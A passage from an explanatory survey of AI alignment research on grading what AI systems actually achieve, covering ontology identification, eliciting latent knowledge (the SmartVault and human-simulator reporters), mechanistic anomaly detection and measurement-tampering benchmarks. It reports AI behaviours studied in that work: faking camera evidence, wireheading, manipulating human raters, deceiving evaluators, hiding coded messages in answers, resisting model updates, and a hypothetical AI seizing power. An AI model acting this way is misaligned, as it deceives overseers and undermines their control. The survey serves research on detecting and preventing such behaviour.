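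In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a related agent that is uncertain about its utility function and treats its observations as evidence about what that function is. Taylor and colleagues list what designers must supply for frameworks of this kind: what a state of the world consists of, a prior over the possible utility functions, and a rule relating those functions to what the agent observes. Defining the ideal agent is straightforward once the designers have all three, but in 2016 Taylor and colleagues thought that specifying them still needed significant research.

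### Carrying a goal into a new model

Suppose the designers do find the right variable, and the agent then replaces its model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for a systematic way to carry the goal across. The programmers have defined a utility function U over the states of the old model. If a function φ translates each state x of the new model into the old one, the agent can use U to score the translation. The translation may be uncertain, so φ gives a probability for each old state y, and the new score is an average:

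U_new(x) = Σ φ(y | x) U(y), summed over all y.

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving between states after every action, and the probability of each sensor reading in every state. With a good pair of translations, either model can be used to make the other's predictions. To test this, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It makes the same comparison in the other direction, and checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings. The agent adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

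In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The table below shows the best translation from ten runs of the search and the scores it gives to each new cell. The last row uses the same translation for a different goal, standing in the third of the old cells.

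| New cell | 1 (left end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Score, if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score, if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The translation maps the right end to the right end, as common sense would suggest. With the other goal, the agent gets half credit for standing in the middle, although nobody decided that the middle was half as good. The translation therefore introduces a small value judgement, like the one carbon-14 would require.

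De Blanc says the method is ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. If two old states give the same readings and respond to every action in the same way, swapping them does not change the total mismatch, so the search has no basis for attaching the goal to one rather than the other. A real sandwich and a perfect simulation of one could be such a pair.

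### Measuring distance from a real sandwich

Taylor and colleagues called the general problem "generalizable environmental goals": building systems that reliably pursue environmental goals, even when they have opportunities to interfere with the evidence used to teach those goals. They sketched an approach that needs no description of a sandwich. A person puts a real one in the room while the AI watches, and the state that the AI's model assigns to that moment becomes the goal state G. The AI then scores any other state S by how close it is to G:

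U(S) = −‖f(S) − f(G)‖.

Here f condenses a very detailed state into a short list of numbers, so the choice of what to keep matters. If f described only the current camera image, a printed picture of a sandwich would count as much as a real one. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing f so that it helps predict what the AI would observe after various future actions. The real sandwich and the printed one look the same now but would look different after the camera moves, so f would have to distinguish them.

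This does not help once the AI has connected itself to a perfect simulation of the room. For that case, they suggest taking the past into account. Just before the AI enters the simulation, it can still turn back and find an empty table, so f should place that moment far from G. If the designers also require f to change slowly, it can't jump close to G in the next moment. Suppose the earlier moment is 10 units from G and f can move by at most 1 unit per step. The first moment in the simulation is then at least 9 units from G.

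However, the same limit would allow f to reach G by the tenth step in the simulation. An honest delivery also turns an empty table into a table with a sandwich, perhaps suddenly, so the limit has to allow that change while ruling out the other. Taylor and colleagues said the idea was worth exploring but still needed to be formalised and tested.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Some of these proposals prevent an agent from seizing its reward, and others prevent it from faking its evidence. Demski sorts what they achieve by distinguishing an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem arises when an agent predicts the reward it will receive and acts to increase it, because such an agent benefits from taking over whatever issues the reward.

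An observation-utility agent uses its current scoring function to score the futures it predicts. Everitt and colleagues' gridworld agent did this, so it had no direct reason to flip the reward switches. But if the function grades camera images, faked images still earn a high score, so it also matters that the function scores the agent's model of the world, as Hibbard proposed.

The problem is harder when the designers cannot write the function down because it has to refer to what people want. For example, an agent that scores its plans by how much a human would like them could raise that score by manipulating the human. One response is to build approval-directed agents, which choose each action by how much approval it would get and do not plan ahead to increase future approval. The designers must then trust a learned model of the human's judgement, and the agent may be less capable than one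 that plans ahead.

Demski finds a similar trap in goals about the world. Suppose an AI first learns a model of the world by predicting its observations. The designers then train a classifier on the states of this model, instead of on images, using examples that people have labelled as bridge-building or not. This lets the AI reject a new kind of fake for the right reason, which is that its own model contains no bridge. And if its model of physics changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the same examples without a formula for rebinding.

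But the classifier might learn that "building a bridge" means any situation that people label as bridge-building for this system. Suppose the labellers made 3 mistakes in 1,000 examples. This unintended concept would match all 1,000 labels, while the intended one would match only 997. More examples can't correct this, because the unintended concept matches whatever label a person gives. An AI with this goal would try to get situations labelled as bridge-building, whether or not a bridge was being built.

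Demski proposes fixing this by having people judge the AI's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify invented situations, including ones where the two concepts give different answers, such as a world in which a bridge stands and nobody is there to label it. But to ask such questions, the AI must be able to explain what it has learned in terms people understand. This is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even where no one can check the report.

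### Human concepts that may match nothing

All these methods assume that the world contains something for the human concept to refer to. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, questions this assumption. He models a human as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world in which most variables are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from light and sound instead of observing them directly. Their goals are functions of these latent variables, and they care about the true values, not their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they will never find out.

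An AI with its own model of the world must then work out which of its variables, if any, correspond to the human's. For example, a person might care about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world or in an accurate model of it corresponds to their happiness. Making the person believe that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy the goal. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as specifying what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to a given latent variable, and what "corresponds" means.

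Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but overlooks a massacre that no picture shows. The AI infers that people want massacres kept out of the news. It has learned the person's estimate of how good each world is, which depends on what the person happened to see.

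Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions would remove the selective pictures, but the person would have to predict what those actions would do, and may lack the time or knowledge. Some actions may not fit into the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into the model of someone a thousand years ago. Watching how people behave has a similar problem, because behaviour also depends on estimates, and it provides no evidence about goals that a person's choices never affect.

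The AI therefore has to choose between the human's model, which may predict the world badly, and a better one, which may not contain the variables that the human cares about. Wentworth thinks the problem is sometimes less severe. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien could recognise the pattern. "Diamond" seems to be a similar concept. People prized diamonds for centuries before anyone knew that they were carbon, and the discovery did not make it unclear which stones the word referred to.

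Demski replied that a general rule for matching models may be the wrong thing to look for, because people have preferences about how to carry on when a concept fails. Someone who stops believing in ghosts usually finds some way to revise the goals that involved them, and an AI could learn which revisions people endorse on reflection. Demski thinks the AI should learn which beliefs people would endorse as well as which goals. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the human does not trust that belief, the human will not trust its plans, however well it understands the goal. Wentworth found this persuasive and leaned towards framing the problem as when a person would defer to the AI's model, and how to translate between that model and their own.

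### Writing the model down

The pointers problem is hardest when the relevant models are inside a brain and a neural network, where they are hard to inspect. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for using an explicit model that people can inspect. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

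For a hypothetical machine that grows diamonds in a heated chamber, the world model would describe how each setting of the gas and power changes the chamber. The specification might require that the chance of the chamber bursting during a run stays below one in a million, and the verifier would check the controller against both the model and the specification. Because the model covers the controller's effects as well as its outputs, the specification can refer to variables that no sensor measures, including hypothetical ones such as how a group of wise people would judge the outcome.

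Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, after which more effort gains nothing. "Make one kilogram of diamond" meets this requirement, but the diamond maximizer's goal of making as much diamond as possible does not. Their examples are mostly about preventing harm, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a device within safe limits, rather than recognising success.

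The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for every input. Weaker ones include a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves as the verifier uses more computing power. All of these guarantees depend on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A guarantee that covers n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

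Someone therefore has to vouch for the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They rank a simulator that is an unexplained neural network low, causal models that experts in the field have fully audited higher, and models proven to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics higher still. Physics alone would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list a range of things people might do, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them.

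Specifications have their own ranking, from the intuitions of human judges up to a complete statement of everything people might want in every context. In the middle are specifications written in logic that use neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. These raise the problem of ontology identification again. If a network decides what counts as a diamond, a proof about "diamonds" is a proof about whatever the network classifies as diamonds, and a mistake in the network carries over to the guarantee.

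Critics may doubt that anyone could model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that such models must be possible if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans. But this shows only that an AI could have such a model, not that people could read it and confirm that it is right. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may fundamentally trade off in some cases, and their main example is human behaviour.

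Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to build these tools that has published detailed plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, the programme's first director, explained that it had cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme would concentrate on tools for modelling and verification, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

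In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moved £18 million from machine learning to those tools. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann judged that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now starts with cybersecurity and plans to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport as the tools mature. An earlier American project offers a precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

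Cybersecurity is also a field where the overseer can see most of what matters. A firewall's specification concerns messages and the contents of memory, which a program can read directly, whereas a specification about diamonds or human health concerns things that must be inferred from sensor readings. Success with firewalls would therefore show that AI can produce proofs on a useful scale, but it would give little evidence about whether people can write a trustworthy model of a physical setting such as a kitchen.

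Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is looking for tools that show them hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and for monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while a system is running. Such a monitor could raise an alarm if the plate seemed to float or the picture froze, but it would not if the wax apricot looked exactly as the model predicted a real one would.

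## Can the grader use what the AI itself knows?

To put a wax apricot on the plate, an AI has to find some wax and shape it, so its model of the world should contain the difference between wax and fruit, even if the overseer's camera can't show it. If a grader could use that knowledge, the overseer would not have to see the difference or write down a model of the kitchen in advance. But someone would still have to find the right knowledge inside the AI and read it correctly.

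### Grading beliefs instead of pictures

To address the problem of the agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, Everitt and colleagues used Hibbard's idea of scoring the agent's own model of the world, which they call belief-based rewards. An agent that plans ahead usually keeps a belief state, a summary of its past actions and observations that it uses to predict future observations. This might be a list of probabilities for different hidden states, or a set of numbers inside a neural network. The reward at time t depends on this belief state, R(Bₜ), instead of the latest observation, R(Oₜ), so observations matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate.

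In their gridworld, the agent can cover its view with four fake diamonds, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. To predict what it would observe after clearing its view, the agent must keep track of the real diamonds while the pictures hide them. A reward function that reads those positions from the belief state gives nothing for the pictures. (A reward function with access to the whole history could also work. In one layout, it could pay only if the agent steps up once, walks right and stops. But anyone who could write that rule could program the walk directly.)

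Belief-based rewards remove the incentive to tamper with the input only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent can get reward by entering belief states that the function misreads. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is going well. If nobody will ever bite, weigh or cut the apricot, training a model only to predict sensor readings does not reward it for storing whether the apricot was wax. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when the evidence makes success clear, which gives it an incentive to produce such evidence if it can.

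The way the agent encodes its beliefs must stay fixed too. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence that an apricot is real rather than wax as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order to (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would now favour wax apricots. An agent that foresees this may resist any update to its model. As with changes to the reward function, the remedy is to make the agent plan as if its present model will stay in use. It then has no reason to influence later versions of the model, provided the reward function is fixed and nothing in the world depends directly on the model's contents.

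Interpreting the belief state is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Hibbard's agent had three switches to choose from, but in a large neural network nobody knows in advance which numbers, if any, represent apricots.

### The vault and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* whether engineers could train an AI to report such knowledge in words. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, which works mainly on the theory of alignment. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors, locks and other devices. The devices are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them.

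1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video gets a high score.

People can't follow the more complicated sequences of actions, so they judge them only by the predicted video. A sequence that lets a thief take the diamond but leaves a screen in front of the camera showing a diamond can score as well as one that stops the thief. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must represent in some form that the screen will be there. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the predictor to report this.

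Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, another part of the network that takes the predictor's internal calculations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Engineers train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. For example, they might let a weak AI operate the vault, so any tampering is clumsy and obvious. They hope the reporter will then answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

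To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables linked by arrows, with a rule for how likely each value of a variable is given the variables that point to it. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country".

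A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds where the predictor places the diamond, checks whether that point is inside the vault, and answers accordingly. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. The table shows how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is in the vault.

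| What happens | Used in training? | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after visibly covering the camera | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after covering the camera between two frames | No | Yes (wrongly) | No | Yes |

Both reporters get every training question right, so the labels do not favour the translator. If people mislabel even a few cases in a predictable way, the human simulator fits the labels better, just as Demski's unintended bridge concept did. A search for plans that satisfy the simulator would again favour plans that fool people.

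Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. The simulator is such a case, though they do not predict that training would produce it. They also make the task easier by asking only simple questions with clear answers, such as whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. They set aside unclear cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond atom by atom over many years. They require a solution to add little to the cost of training, because developers might otherwise use the cheaper AI without it.

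### From honest answers to grades

With an honest reporter, the overseer could ask about each plan whether the diamond would still be on its pedestal and whether the camera would show what was happening in the room. The overseer could reject the plan if the answer to either question was "no", even without knowing how the tampering worked.

The grade would be a function g(o, z) of the observation o and the predictor's internal state z, instead of a function g(o) of the observation alone. Two plans with identical videos could then get different grades. The proof that no function of the observation can score both correctly would apply only if the predictor also could not tell their outcomes apart.

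For broader goals, Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately silly example. Suppose the best way to train a highly intelligent AI is to make it bake cakes and have people rate them from 1 to 10. The AI eventually seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. Christiano and colleagues want the knowledge such an AI would acquire without training an AI that seeks high ratings. People with AI assistance would use an honest reporter to interpret a world model as good as that AI's. They would then score predicted futures by a cautious rule that favors keeping people safe, keeping options open and leaving hard questions to people in the future. A new AI would learn from those scores.

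Such scores would rest mostly on ordinary facts, such as whether people are alive and free to deliberate, so even a reporter limited to simple questions might be enough. Christiano and colleagues thought that getting honest reports was much of the difficulty of the whole plan. The plan would not guarantee inner alignment, because the new AI might behave well in training and then pursue something else.

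### Proposals and counterexamples

Better labels would expose some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all of them. To produce such labels, one person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then label the result. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and the observer checks only three others, a reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred will get it right, but it will still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. The same problem arises if the operator has AI assistants or if people install extra sensors that the AI does not know about, because a reporter might also predict what people would conclude with that help.

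Other proposals assume that both reporters fit the labels and try to penalise something about how the simulator works. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, whereas the translator needs only a conversion rule for each concept in the question, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the size of the simulator depends only on the human's model, and the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator needs a billion parameters. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, a translator with a million might be enough. If it represents the world as physical fields, the translator must work out atoms from the fields, then molecules, then diamonds. That might take ten billion parameters, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

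Penalising computing time faces the same objection, but here the translator has an advantage because it can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about what happened, while the simulator must reason from the video as a person would. This helps only if the training questions are hard to answer from the human's model but easy to answer from the predictor's. A question about an encrypted message, for example, might be too hard to answer from either. Christiano and colleagues left open whether someone could assemble a dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage.

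A variant penalises reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. This penalises the simulator because it needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first tampers with the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody could find out. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering succeeds, its results are enough to show that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by answering "safe" from those results, but it will be wrong whenever the thief takes the diamond.

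The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas in early 2022, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Several proposals relied on the fact that a simulator gives the same answer about any two worlds with identical videos, while a translator's answers depend on what happened. Training could therefore reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state.

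However, a reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a string of digits that determines the outcome of a simulated dice roll. If a person who watched the video would think there was a 5% chance of a hidden theft, the reporter can use the digits to answer "stolen" in about one case in twenty. Its answers then vary with the state and always look plausible, but they are unrelated to which diamonds are missing.

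To rule out random answers, training could reward the reporter for useful ones. A second AI would use the answers to guess the predictor's internal state, and better guesses would give the reporter a higher reward. But the reporter could pass on information in code, for instance by choosing between "yes, it is" and "it is there" depending on what it needed to convey. If the designers allowed only "yes" and "no", it could put the code in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as questions about the far side of the Moon. Simple consistency checks would make such codes harder to compute. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals with safeguards of this kind, because defeating them required the extra assumption that an efficient code still existed.

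One proposal is to penalise a reporter during training if its answer jumps when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. This resembles the requirement by Taylor and colleagues that a description of the world should change slowly. Imagine a series of thefts in which a screen goes up in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The first nine attempts are visible on the video, but in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The world hardly changes between the ninth and the tenth, yet the simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe". But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly while representing a large change in the world, so an honest reporter's answer would have to jump as well.

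Another idea is to start with a predictor simple enough to translate easily, then improve the predictor and the reporter together in small steps. This matches a common view among machine-learning researchers that an AI trained to be honest early will stay honest, because each later update is small. The center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of making predictions and at first gives it little weight. An honest reporter would need a second translator for the new method, and adding a simulator for that part might be simpler. The reporter could then be honest about some of the predictor's conclusions and not about others.

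Most of these counterexamples assume, perhaps wrongly, that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor. If large networks represent diamonds and cameras in roughly the way people do, translation could be easy, and training on simple questions might be enough. Christiano and colleagues considered this possible but did not want safety to depend on it. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some solution works in every case.

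### Would a guaranteed solution prove too much?

According to one argument, no algorithm could solve this problem with a guarantee, because such an algorithm would be too powerful. The argument is about automated ontology identification, which means linking an AI's model to human concepts without a person working out each link. Suppose an algorithm takes a suitable predictor and a limited set of correctly labelled cases, and produces a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set. The designers could add the new cases to the set, run the algorithm again, and keep repeating this until they had extended a small collection of easy labels to every case that the question covers.

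Some of those cases seem to depend on what people value. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond would be as good as before. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't show why the reversal matters for one and not the other, and that information would have to come from somewhere. This suggests that no such algorithm exists, though the argument stops short of a formal contradiction.

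The reply is that the argument starts with questions that have clear answers and then moves to questions that don't, while the guarantees cover only the first kind. Repeating the process would extend the labels only to other clear cases. If the guarantees also covered unclear cases, they would be implausible from the start, and their strange consequences would be unsurprising. A reporter can also be useful without settling every question. It could answer "ambiguous" about the mirror-image dog, and the AI could look for a plan that leaves the dog as it was.

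Allowing for a few errors also weakens the argument. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is about 37%. The designers could train several reporters and accept only the answers they all give, but this helps much less if the reporters learn from the same data and make the same mistakes.

The reply seems right about the vault, where a clear answer often exists even though people can't find it. It is less reassuring for a word like "healthy", because the reporter must distinguish reversing the dog, which makes the question unclear, from reversing the diamond, which does not. The overseer could instead ask whether the dog will be able to digest its food, but would first have to think of that question.

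### Does the picture look normal for the normal reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch tampering by examining how the predictor reaches its prediction. The plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) begins with cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is. Researchers would try to explain, in terms of the predictor's own calculations, why it predicts a steady picture of a diamond. If the predictor worked like a physics simulator, the explanation might be that light keeps bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes.

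For a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted picture. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation fails. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, this method flags unusual workings inside the model, which can occur even when the input looks ordinary.

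A predictor may have many reasons for predicting the same picture, and nobody has labelled them good or bad. Suppose the designers know only that tampering accounts for at most a small share ε of the training cases. They call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of those cases. They then reject a new plan if some plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe.

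For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in training for one of three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), a defence stops the thief (9.9%), or someone has tampered with the camera (0.1%). Let ε be 0.5%. The first two reasons together explain 99.9% of cases, so they form a plausibly good set. That set does not explain a picture produced by tampering, so the method rejects a plan that tampers with the camera. It accepts a plan that defends the diamond, because no set that leaves out successful defences can explain 99.5% of cases.

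If defences and tampering each occur in 0.1% of training cases, the absence of thieves alone explains the other 99.8%. The method then rejects a clever new defence as well as tampering. This is a serious limitation for an overseer who wants the AI to find solutions that people have not thought of.

The Alignment Research Center suggested reducing such false alarms with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, just as they do when nobody tries to steal it. When a thief fakes both readings, they agree because of the thief's plan. The method would trace the two readings back to their common cause and check whether it was the usual one. This requires a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations automatically, and the center had neither.

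The Alignment Research Center had mostly set this work aside by 2026, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view, not the organisation's. Nobody had managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The center was concentrating on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights (the numbers it learns in training), without relying on samples of that behaviour. It hopes to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, even if no test has triggered it, and then train the network until the estimate is low enough.

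That plan also needs a mathematically defined function that scores an AI's outputs or the resulting states of the world, which the researcher discusses under the heading "Aligned to What?" The function may be too slow to use directly, but it must distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the center's agenda. An accurate estimate of how often an AI fails a test would be of limited use if the AI could pass by hacking the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection might help to define a better test, but only if someone gets it to work.

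### A theorem about feedback on behaviour

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the choice between the two reporters. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the AI's decisions and diamonds for its score. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a decision shows what information the AI has when it decides.

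Their first example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Whether the sun was shining is a latent variable called Y. It affects the measurements, so the AI can guess it from them. But the developers have no record of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the score.

An answer is truthful if it is correct. Friedl and colleagues call it honest if it is the AI's own best guess. Let Pr_A be the probabilities in the AI's model of the world, and let x be everything it observes. The answer y is honest if

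Pr_A(Y = y | x) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | x) for every possible answer y′.

If the AI thinks sunshine is 60% likely and fog 40% likely, "sunshine" is the honest answer even if there was fog. A football referee who ignores the linesmen's accurate reports because he wrongly believes they were bribed makes honest calls that are false.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, for almost all environments of a certain kind, an AI's best guesses are always correct if it is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the answer. Its honest answers are then also true, so rewarding true answers in training also rewards honest ones. The difficulty is that the evaluator can only reward answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

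If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, the AI scores highest on those questions by giving the evaluator's wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that every AI that does as well as possible in such training is dishonest. They call such an AI an "evaluation simulator", a more general term for a human simulator. If the mistakes follow no pattern, the AI can't predict them and may still score highest by giving its own best guess.

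Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 10,000 programs as working or faulty, but would miss a subtle fault in another program. The AI could aim to give the label most likely to be true, or the label the engineer would give. The same answers are best for both goals on all 10,000 programs, so training that judges only those answers may produce an AI with either goal, but the goals require different answers for the program with the subtle fault. No training method that judges only the AI's answers is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

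The proof formalises what Christiano and colleagues had argued about the vault, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely. It relies on the assumption that training is "indifferent" between AIs that do equally well on the training distributions, so that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Real training methods favour some networks over others that fit the data equally well, and the theorem does not show whether this preference helps the honest one. Penalties on complexity or computing time are meant to create a preference that does, so the theorem does not rule out that they could work.

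Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the problem of linking human concepts to an unfamiliar model of the world. This makes their result stronger, because training on behaviour can fail even without that problem. But a method that worked under their assumption might still fail for an AI that has no variable for "diamond".

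Economists have scoring rules under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. These rules work when someone can check what happened and reward the forecaster accordingly. The goal of ELK is an AI that stays honest even when nobody can check and no reward depends on the answer.

The theorem does not rule out methods that look at more than behaviour. If researchers could identify an AI's beliefs from its internal calculations, they could reward answers that match those beliefs, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research in this direction. Experiments have tested whether simple detectors can find such beliefs in existing models, but a detector that works on these models could still fail in the worst case. One of the center's counterexamples is a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that examining it reveals nothing useful about how it works.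 Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program this way.

In response, Alignment Research Center's 2026 plan is to watch the network while it learns and record each new piece of structure as training adds it. In principle, the record could include scientific facts the network has learned that people don't yet know. The researcher says the center does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in this way.

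## How well do detectors of false measurements and hidden knowledge work?

To test a detector of false evidence, researchers need cases where they know the truth but don't give it to the detector. They usually make these cases themselves, by writing programs that fake a measurement or by training a model to give false answers. Many detectors are probes, small classifiers whose input is a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text). A common score is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen genuine case above a randomly chosen fake. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

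### A diamond in a list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a "diamond". A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code, and three measurements check the result: the greatest shine of any item in the list, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the list's printed description includes the word "Diamond". If the code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the functions that report shine and description, the robber can remove the diamond and all three measurements will still indicate that it is there.

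The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code, then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. They had 5,000 trusted examples, built from simple actions that never fake a measurement, so the measurements could serve as true labels. They also had 20,000 untrusted examples with measurements but no true labels. In 10% of these, all three measurements were positive even though the diamond was gone. A detector that had learned only to predict whether the measurements were positive would get every trusted example right, just as a human simulator answers every training question about the vault correctly.

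Three other datasets had the same structure.

| Dataset | Trusted examples | A fake success | Did any technique beat the simple baselines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about an AI told to make a profit | Simply written stories | The AI deceives the auditor instead of making the money | Yes |
| Texts rewritten according to a list of rules | Texts where no other rule imitates the one in question | Other rules give the text the same features | Yes, but the scores stayed well below the ceiling |
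| Computer functions with test cases | Functions of up to four lines | The function passes every test but is wrong | No |

The simple baselines trained the model further, either on the trusted examples alone or on the measurements from all the examples. The most successful technique used the fact that clumsy tampering often falsifies some measurements and not others. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed, then applied it to examples in which every measurement was positive. Another technique removed from the activations the direction that best predicted the measurements, in the hope that a probe trained on the rest would detect the diamond.

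Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that the best original scores were 0.95 for the diamond programs and 0.86 for the stories, where 1 is perfect detection. A probe trained with true labels, however, was nearly perfect on the stories. When Daniels and colleagues reran the same technique, it scored 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect that chance differences in training the predictor explain the improvement.

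Looking for inconsistent measurements can't work if the actor's tampering always succeeds. The datasets of rewritten texts and computer functions contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, which may be why the technique did worse on them. Daniels and colleagues tested a method called ACE that ignores the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted examples but confidently disagree about some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one detects whether the diamond is there and the other whether the measurements are positive. ACE came within 0.01 of the best technique on the diamond programs and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories.

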